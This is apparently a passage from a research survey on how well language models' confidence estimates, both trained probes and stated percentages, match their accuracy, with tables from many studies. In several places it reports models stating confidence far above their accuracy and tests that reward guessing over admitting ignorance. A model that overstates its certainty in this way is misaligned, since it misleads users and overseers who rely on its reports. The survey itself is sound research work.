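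The mathematics averages in the table make the fall in ranking look a little larger than it is, because they give two small sets of competition problems the same weight as two larger sets. The model solved only eight of the 60 competition problems, so the AUROC on them is very uncertain. On the larger sets, the probe's AUROC was 0.75 and 0.82.

The assessor's outputs tended to cluster around 0.5 whatever the question. Its ECE on TriviaQA was only 0.03 because the model's accuracy there happened to be close to 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are very hard for most models, the outputs were about 50 percentage points too high. A single good calibration figure on an unfamiliar dataset is therefore weak evidence that a predictor transfers.

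The calibration error depended on the training subject. A probe that Li and colleagues trained on programming problems had an ECE of 0.67 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.17 for the probe trained on mathematics. The programming probe's average confidence was close to 70%, though the model got 3.5% of the questions right. The probe's AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

CoCA uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write a confidence before its answer. After training only on mathematics, the 7-billion-weight model ranked its right answers above its wrong ones about equally well across subjects, with an AUROC of 0.71 on mathematics, 0.72 on code and 0.69 on factual questions. Its confidence matched its accuracy less closely outside mathematics, with ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.16 on code and 0.26 on factual questions. The 3-billion-weight model's AUROC was less steady, falling from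 0.88 on mathematics to 0.67 on code.

### One model, three outcomes

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, also used reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their model states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The table gives results for the second confidence, from a model with 7 billion weights. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The last column is the Brier score of a constant prediction equal to the model's accuracy on that set.

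| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.806 | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.809 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.585 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.669 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |

On TriviaQA the ranking was as good as on mathematics, and the scale was only slightly off. On GPQA the ranking mostly failed. Calibration training cut the model's ECE on GPQA from 0.419 to 0.093 but barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.584 to 0.585. The model had learned to be less confident about science without getting better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones. Its Brier score was slightly worse than a constant prediction's.

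A larger model, with 30 billion weights, did much better on GPQA, with an AUROC of 0.731 and an ECE of 0.025. On SimpleQA it did no better than the small one, with an AUROC of 0.673 and an even higher ECE of 0.399.

*CALIBER* also shows that a test on familiar questions can slightly favour a model whose confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar ones. In normal training, the model's confidence before reasoning is trained to predict its success rate over several attempts, and its confidence after answering is trained to predict the grade of that particular answer. Finlay and colleagues trained another copy with the two targets swapped. On mathematics, the small model with swapped targets did slightly better than the normal one, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.130. But its ECE was worse on both TriviaQA (0.128 against 0.082) and SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296).

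### When accuracy and the questions change together

SimpleQA is a good test of the assumption behind the base-rate formula because its questions are of a new kind and accuracy on them is much lower. The small *CALIBER* model's accuracy fell from 78% on mathematics to 5% on SimpleQA. If the assumption held, an answer with 90% confidence would have only about a 12% chance of being right.

The published scores allow a rough check of whether wrong answers received the same confidence on SimpleQA as on mathematics. For a calibrated predictor, the average confidence on wrong answers equals the Brier score divided by the share of wrong answers, which on mathematics is 0.130/0.220, or about 59%. If wrong answers on SimpleQA received the same average confidence, the average over all SimpleQA answers would be about 60%, since 95% of them were wrong. But with an accuracy of 5% and an ECE of 0.296,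 that average was at most 35%.

The model had therefore lowered its confidence a lot on these questions, but not nearly enough. The formula's assumption was false because wrong answers got much lower confidence than before, so the 12% is unreliable too. For questions this unfamiliar, knowing the new accuracy doesn't replace grading some of the new answers.

Confidence sometimes hardly changes on questions unlike the training set. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B with cross-entropy on ARC-Easy, a set of fairly easy school science questions. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option, not as the output of a separate confidence predictor.

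| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4% |

If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence stayed between about 97% and 99% on all four sets, while its accuracy fell by up to 21 points. SciQ was also new to the model, but the model happened to be about as accurate on it as on ARC-Easy, so the ECE hardly changed. A predictor can therefore look robust on a new dataset simply because the model finds the new questions as easy as the old ones.

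### Agreement across languages and datasets

A predictor can also learn from whether two answers agree, without grades. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) sample two answers to each question and record only whether they match. They use binary cross-entropy to train a logistic regression on the model's hidden state to predict a match, then correct its output with isotonic regression on separate questions. A simpler version skips the logistic regression and corrects the average probability of the tokens in the response.

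The method's confidence is guaranteed to approach the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows. Zollo and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only when new questions come from the same source, so they separately tested what happens when the source changes. The table gives average ECE when the correction came from the test dataset and when it came from another dataset in the same field. The mathematics results cover nine models and the question-answering results cover six.

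| Method | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | Questions, same set | Questions, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Trained predictor, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

A correction fitted on a different dataset made token probabilities worse than no correction (0.140 against 0.101), even though both datasets contain mathematical problems. The correction, isotonic regression, can create ties between answers but can't reverse their order, so the problem is in the values of the probabilities. Differences in accuracy between the datasets may be part of the cause. One of the nine models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, got 87% of the problems right in one dataset and 46% in the other.

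The trained predictor also lost much of its advantage on mathematics, but it still did slightly better than the uncorrected probabilities. On general questions, both corrected methods still did much better than the uncorrected probabilities.

Changing the language hurt calibration less. Zollo and colleagues split eight languages into two groups, such as Romance and non-Romance, then fitted the method on one group and tested it on the other. The average ECE was 0.076 for the trained predictor and 0.081 for the corrected token probabilities, compared with 0.135 without correction.

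The change of dataset barely affected agreement among 100 samples, because nothing in that measure is fitted to a dataset. Its ECE on general questions was about 0.14 either way, because how often the models' samples agree differs from how often they are right.

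## What the predictor has learned to track

Whether a trained predictor still works on new kinds of question depends on what it learned from the grades. Suppose it gives 30% confidence to a model's answer about the date of a little-known treaty. The predictor may be tracking self-knowledge, using information in the hidden states about whether the model knows this date. It may instead be tracking topic difficulty, having learned that the model often gets treaty dates wrong. Or it may be tracking output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's answers to one question are on a single option, right or wrong. In that case, the confidence would be low because the model divides its probability among several dates.

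| What the predictor tracks | On a new subject | If another model trains on the same grades | On a confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Still works | The other model does worse | Low confidence |
| Topic difficulty | Fails | The other model does as well | Low only if the topic is known to be hard |
| Output consistency | Still works | The other model does worse | High confidence |

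A predictor can also combine these signals. Self-knowledge and output consistency are the hardest to tell apart, because they differ only on confident errors.

### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects which questions a particular model can answer or how hard a question is for any model. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, while model B was trained on one pass through it, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After training both to predict P(IK) on trivia, the researchers looked at the test questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B.

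| Which model was right | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

A and B were each more confident on the questions they got right themselves. If P(IK) reflected only a difficulty that all models share, both would have been more confident on the same set of questions. But the differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points, and they could still come from each model being better at some topics than others. Each predictor was trained on its own model's grades, so A's could have learned that A is good at geography, and B's that B is good at film.

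The researchers ruled out this explanation by training both models on A's grades, then training fresh copies of both on B's grades. Both models predicted A's success with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's success, model B had an AUROC of 0.872 and model A had 0.846. These figures are consistent with a model gaining about 0.013 when it predicts its own success, and B having an equal advantage over A regardless of whose grades they are trained on. Both effects are small enough that another training run might change them.

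P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt. When a 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%, although the training had used only questions without supporting text. Across many trivia questions, short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short article.

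Hints had a similar effect on the GSM8K word problems. P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct solution. Hints with faulty reasoning gave lower values than correct hints but still partly misled the predictor. Hints taken from other problems lowered P(IK).

Output consistency can explain these results, but topic difficulty alone can't, because adding an article doesn't change the question's topic. An article about Idaho makes "Idaho" by far the most likely answer, and a plausible but faulty solution can make a wrong number more likely. The response to faulty hints is therefore some evidence for output consistency over self-knowledge.

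### One model judging another

Kapoor and colleagues compare a predictor that relies on topic difficulty to a person who speaks only English but has a record of how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language. That person can recognise which language the friend is speaking and guess how likely a mistake is without understanding what the friend says.

To test how well a predictor could do from topic difficulty alone, they kept the questions and grades in its training set but replaced the model's answers with incorrect answer options. The predictor could then learn which questions the model tended to get wrong, but not what a right answer looks like. It did about as well as the probe on frozen features and much worse than the same predictor trained on the real answers. Topic difficulty therefore explains much of these predictors' performance, but the adapted predictor also learns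 to judge the answer itself.

Kapoor and colleagues also replaced the language model's hidden states with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate program computes from the text. These embeddings contain no information about what happened inside the model that answered. A classifier trained on them still roughly matched the probe on open-ended questions. A predictor built on Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than one built on LLaMA-2 7B itself.

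This last result is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it may seem, because a judge that sees the answer can use its own knowledge of the subject. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with larger models. Qwen2.5-72B, which got 83.5% of MMLU questions right, was better at judging both models' answers than Llama3-70B, which got 78.3%.

They therefore repeated the comparison with the answers hidden. The two models now predicted Llama's success about equally well, with Llama's predictions correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But always predicting that Llama would be right would also have scored about 78%, so this measure leaves little room for either model to show an advantage.

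Stronger evidence for shared difficulty comes from Xiao and colleagues, who trained a single Qwen3-8B predictor on the grades of eight models. With the amount of training matched, its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of separate predictors trained for each model. Grades from one model evidently help predict where another will fail.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this overlap can also hide self-knowledge. Pairs of the paper's three main models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. When Gemma's hidden states predict that Gemma will succeed, they also predict fairly well that Llama will. So a probe on an outside model can match a probe on the model itself, even if both models have private information.

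Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes on models' hidden states for the question alone, and tested them separately on questions where two models' grades differed. Across all questions, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage. Where the grades differed, they predicted whether its factual answers were correct better than any other model's hidden states did, closing about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. This advantage appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. In mathematics there was no advantage at any depth, perhaps because a problem's difficulty is visible in its text, whereas whether a model knows a fact depends on what it has read.

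The advantage on facts is real but has little practical use by itself. The disputed TriviaQA questions are hard to predict. In a version of the experiment with a fourth, larger model, the published differences imply that the models' own probes averaged an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 across layers on these questions, barely better than guessing.

### Evidence for introspection

The best-known evidence that models have private information about themselves comes from predicting behaviour rather than correctness. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their replies to prompts, such as the second character, without writing the replies. They fine-tuned Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted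 Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without training it on any questions about hypothetical replies. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Memorised facts about the old model can't explain why the predictions matched the new behaviour more often.

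Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would say and then reads off the property in question, such as the second character of its reply. If so, a model could also work out how strongly it favours one answer (its output consistency), but it still couldn't tell whether that answer is true. They note that the second character is a simple function of the reply, whereas correctness depends on facts the model can't access directly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model that merely simulates its own processing would produce the same results, without any separate ability to monitor itself.

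The advantage has limits. Models predicted properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review, no better than if they had always guessed the most common outcome. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama (76.5% to 74.5%).

Newer studies conflict on whether models know their own behaviour better than other models do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped to predict it more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. Neither result shows that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

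Hidden states seem to contain more information than the spread of the model's output. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) looked at points in a text where a small model was unsure of the next token. The model may be unsure because it lacks a fact, such as which country a certain lake is in, or because many continuations are equally reasonable, in which case more knowledge wouldn't help.

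Linear probes trained only on the small model's hidden states predicted whether a much larger model would be confident, with an AUROC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia still scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as computer code. Separate probes were trained for narrow ranges of the small model's uncertainty, so they couldn't succeed just by measuring how spread out its output was. This is evidence of a limited kind of self-knowledge, in which an unsure model can tell whether it lacks a fact or whether several continuations are reasonable. It doesn't show that a model can detect its mistake when it is sure of a false answer.

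### Accuracy near the training data, consistency far from it

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, compared trained confidence with output consistency directly. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of every option from a single run. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option, and output consistency as

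1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of their probabilities. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

The questions came from five dataset variants: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) with four and with ten options, MedMCQA (medical questions) with four, and generated arithmetic problems with four and with ten. The researchers split the questions by topic, so no topic appeared in both the training set and the test set. The test topics were computer science, history and philosophy for MMLU-Pro, ophthalmology, physiology and skin for MedMCQA, and easy multiplication for arithmetic. Each predictor consisted of low-rank adapters and a linear probe at the end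 of the network, and the researchers trained each model five times on each variant.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this gain may come from replacing a written number with a probe, but confidence improved for every model on every dataset.

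Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence on the medical test questions formed a U when plotted against accuracy. It was high where the model nearly always chose the right option, lower at intermediate accuracy, and high again on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing among four options, although accuracy often did. The same confidence values lay close to a straight line when plotted against output consistency, and their correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

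The researchers then tested every predictor on all five test sets. The table gives the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a negative number means confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
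| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five sets | −0.13 |

The difference is how close the test questions are to the training questions. Easy multiplication closely resembles the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set, whereas philosophy is further from physics or law. Arithmetic itself is not special, since predictors trained on other subjects also followed consistency on arithmetic questions.

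Yax and colleagues measured the average distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its 100 nearest training questions. The greater this distance, the closer confidence tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only part of the variation.

On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence first came to track consistency on both training and test questions. With more training, it tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the test topics it still tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. The later training had mostly taught the models which individual training questions they got right.

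The researchers also retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network, to address the possible objection that a probe at the end sits beside the output, where the option probabilities are easy to read. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On the medical and general questions, confidence still followed consistency as closely, relative to accuracy, as before. On arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency largely disappeared, falling from +0.27 to +0.02.

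### Why consistency is the best guess, whatever the loss

A short calculation shows why training should produce this pattern. Suppose the predictor knows only the option probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and that these are calibrated, so option i is right with probability pᵢ. If option i is right, the model's accuracy on the question is pᵢ. The expected accuracy is therefore

Σ pᵢ × pᵢ = Σ pᵢ².

The best prediction, the sum of the squared option probabilities, is 0.25 for four equally likely options and 0.94 for probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. It rises as the probability concentrates on fewer options and never falls below chance, as in the medical results. To do better, the predictor needs other information about which option is true, such as the model's past failures on similar questions.

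Yax and colleagues trained with squared error on the model's accuracy rather than binary cross-entropy on right-or-wrong grades. They didn't compare the two losses, but their finding probably carries over to cross-entropy, because both losses are lowest when the confidence equals the expected accuracy given the information available to the predictor. Cross-entropy corrects near-certain mistakes more strongly, so the model might learn about its errors on training questions sooner, but it would still lack the missing information about new topics.

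The study also tested only small models, with weights compressed to 4 bits each, on multiple-choice questions they answered without reasoning. A model that reasons for several pages may not be able to predict how concentrated its final answers will be, just as Binder and colleagues' models couldn't predict properties of long replies.

All five test sets also used the same lettered format, which may have helped consistency transfer. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was uniformly low on story completion, which suggests that a change of format can prevent a predictor from using a signal that would otherwise transfer.

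### Confident errors

Confident errors are the hardest case because a model learns from text that contains false claims as well as true ones. Yax and colleagues argue that if a model has learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, both can produce the same internal signal, and the mistake may be undetectable from the model's internals. Asking again doesn't always expose the mistake either. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each of their trivia questions. All three repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. With 99 questions per model, these shares are very rough, but they show that the problem isn't confined to small models.

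Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors on a larger scale in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew from a few billion weights to about 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much rarer, so consistent ones made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

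The table shows how well several methods separated Llama3.1-8B's right answers on SciQ from each kind of error, measured by AUROC.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) without training | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

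Agreement fails almost by definition, since these are errors on which the samples agree. The SciQ probe scored 0.79, much better than guessing, so the hidden states or the question itself must contain some sign of confident errors. Topic difficulty could explain part of this, and the lower score after training on TriviaQA is consistent with that. These figures probably also overstate how well a probe would do with an ordinary training set, which mixes different kinds of error, because Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind.

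A second model helps because different models tend to hold different false beliefs. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. This is compatible with the high agreement Ashuach and colleagues found, because they counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, even if their answers differed.

A helper model can improve error detection even when it is smaller than the model being checked. For Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on SciQ, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the smaller Llama3.2-3B, given the same answers, had an AUROC of 0.813, and combining the two probes raised it to 0.845. With Llama3.1-70B as the helper, the combination reached 0.879, hardly more than the 0.874 of the larger model's probe alone.

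## Confidence stated in words by released models

When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, the number in its reply comes from different training than the output of a trained confidence predictor, even though both may read "95%". Binary cross-entropy pushes the predictor's number down when it gives 95% to a wrong answer. Pretraining has no such step, because the loss on the token "95" depends only on whether a person wrote "95" at that point in a document, regardless of whether that person was right. Later training usually scores whole replies, and unless the score compares the number with the outcome, a model is rewarded equally for writing 95% and 60%, even when 60% better reflects its chance of being right.

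The stated number can still be informative, because the network computes it from the same hidden states that a probe would read. But it also follows human habits, such as rounding. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 to mid-2025 for probabilities. On one test, the six ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did so in 61%. The researchers could also read token probabilities from three of the models, and fewer than 1% of those were multiples of 5%.

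### Training on human feedback and on grades

Reinforcement learning can also distort a model's token probabilities. Suppose option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. But if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that picks A with probability a gets an average reward of 0.7a + 0.3(1−a), which is highest when a is 1. Training on human feedback, where the model learns to produce the kind of reply people prefer in comparisons, has a similar effect if raters usually prefer A.

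In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their model looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions after training on human feedback, but that raising the temperature largely fixed it. At a temperature of 2.5, for example, a 99% to 1% split between two answers becomes 86% to 14%. Raising the temperature corrects the probabilities of the answer letters. It would make a written confidence such as "95%" more random, but wouldn't lower it to "86%".

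*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, often with about half the ECE. Michael and colleagues found a smaller advantage in most of their comparisons for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. But they point out that comparing stated confidence with token probabilities is a problem when a model reasons first, because once the reasoning has named option C, the probability of the token "C" is close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was.

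Stated confidence may rise after pretraining. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, give average stated confidence for three small open models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's averages on various tests were between 59% and 67%, and Llama-3.1-8B's were between 19% and 52%. After tuning, both models averaged 88%. Mistral-7B averaged 63% after tuning, which was within its earlier range. The comparison is rough because the questions may have differed, and it doesn't show which part of the later training caused the increases. One plausible cause is that human raters prefer confident-sounding replies.

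Another possible cause is how developers grade answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model scores best by never admitting ignorance. If wrong answers lose a point, the same guess averages −0.6, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

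AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall on 41 topics, uses the second rule. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best accuracy of any model on the test in June 2026, but ranked only 15th on a measure of how often models admit ignorance instead of answering wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar trade-off. Opus 5 gave 11% more right answers than Opus 4.8 and 6% more wrong ones. If these are percentage points, it attempted about 17 more questions in every 100 and gained about 5 points on the net score, so the extra wrong answers don't prove that it answered too often.

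A count of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can't show whether a model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. None of the tests in the card's section on honesty and hallucinations compares stated probabilities with outcomes. One is called "overconfidence", but it measures whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. Opus 5 got nearly full marks on that test, but Anthropic also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

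### Fifteen models on the same 200 questions

*Confidence Bench* scores stated probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. A quarter are multi-step calculations, a quarter ask for exact words from well-known books, and a quarter ask for facts the model couldn't have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

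The models had to give a letter as their answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 as their confidence, and were told that 25 meant a random guess. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which now have successors, answered every question three times. A human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question. The table gives some of the results. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the Brier score a model would get if its confidence on every question equaled its overall accuracy.

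| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
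| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leading models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.6's score is 44% lower than its constant's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's is only 28% lower, because much of Gemini's good score comes from being right more often. The volunteer did best by this measure, with a score about half that of the corresponding constant. But one person with a search engine is a weak human baseline, and the difference between the volunteer's Brier score and the leaders' is smaller than the variation in the leaders' scores between runs.

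ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and writing 25% each time. Five of the 15 did worse than that. That alone doesn't make their confidence useless, because a model that is right 70% of the time and writes 70% on every answer would score 0.21. The last column is a fairer comparison, since it allows for each model's accuracy. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than the same number on every answer.

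More reasoning mostly improved Brier scores. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. Its stated confidence was mostly either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the answers given the higher confidence were often wrong.

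Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories. On the questions about unknowable facts, the best models tended to state 25% confidence, as the prompt suggested for a guess, but they were right more than 25% of the time. Some of the correct options may have looked more plausible than the wrong ones.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Overconfidence is still the more common finding. Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before running their study, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. On average, the 11 models they tested stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but results differed greatly between tests. The table compares confidence with accuracy on logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

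| Model | LSAT confidence | LSAT accuracy | SAT confidence | SAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 36% | 79% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 45% | 83% | 99% |
| o3 | 82% | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% | 93% | 99% |

GPT-4o was 50 points overconfident on the logic problems and 14 points underconfident on the reading questions. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on both. Only 86 logic problems remained after the researchers removed questions that at least one model hadn't answered in a usable form, but GPT-4o's gap is far too large to be due to chance.

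Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known of it in people since the 1970s. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 40 points plus half its accuracy. It will state 60% on questions it gets right 40% of the time, 80% on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and 90% on questions it always gets right. The model is therefore overconfident, calibrated or underconfident depending on the questions, so no single figure for its overconfidence applies to all of them.

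Logic problems and reading questions differ in more than difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. A typical question gives the information that an American man has lived to at least 25, asks at what age he will die, and asks how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the age, or the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, the true chance of success is

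Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance that such a person lives to age i and qᵢ is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before the next birthday. Both come from US government life tables. The test therefore compares stated confidence with a known probability instead of a single right-or-wrong grade.

The models were overconfident with a margin of one year, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of success was 9.6%. They were underconfident with a margin of 20 years, where the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Their guesses were nearly as good as the best possible ones, which would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. The reasoning models' guesses succeeded 54.2% of the time and the chat models' 52.8%. The two groups differed much more in confidence. Reasoning models averaged 53.5%, with an ECE of 0.037, and chat models averaged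 66.5%, with an ECE of 0.150. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with difficulty.

Some models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and half of o3's. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers dropped all suspect replies, but this left only 35 of Gemini's 751. Memorisation is less of a concern when comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with GPT-4o, since neither showed more than a trace of it. Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.040, and GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.085.

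### How much the wording matters

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how someone asks for it, whereas a trained predictor gives the same number whenever it receives the same input. Meyer and colleagues kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked about each answer in three ways. They first asked how likely the answer was to be right, then paraphrased that question, and then asked how likely the answer was to be wrong and subtracted the result from 1. The table shows how far the second and third numbers were from the first.

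| Model | New wording | Average change | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Chance of being wrong | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chance of being wrong | 0.066 | 6.1% |

If a system sent every answer with confidence below 80% to a human reviewer, changing the wording would therefore change its decision on four to nine of the 99 answers. Some of these changes may be random for Sonnet 5, which ran at its default temperature, and the study did not repeat identical requests for comparison. Chance is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek, which ran at a temperature of 0.

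Yet the same study found that stated confidence ranked answers very well. When the models wrote a number along with the answer, the AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement among three further samples gave only 0.765 and 0.790. Both findings can hold because small changes in the numbers can move many answers across a threshold while still leaving most wrong answers with lower confidence than most right ones. A developer who relies on a threshold should choose it using the exact wording that the finished system will use.

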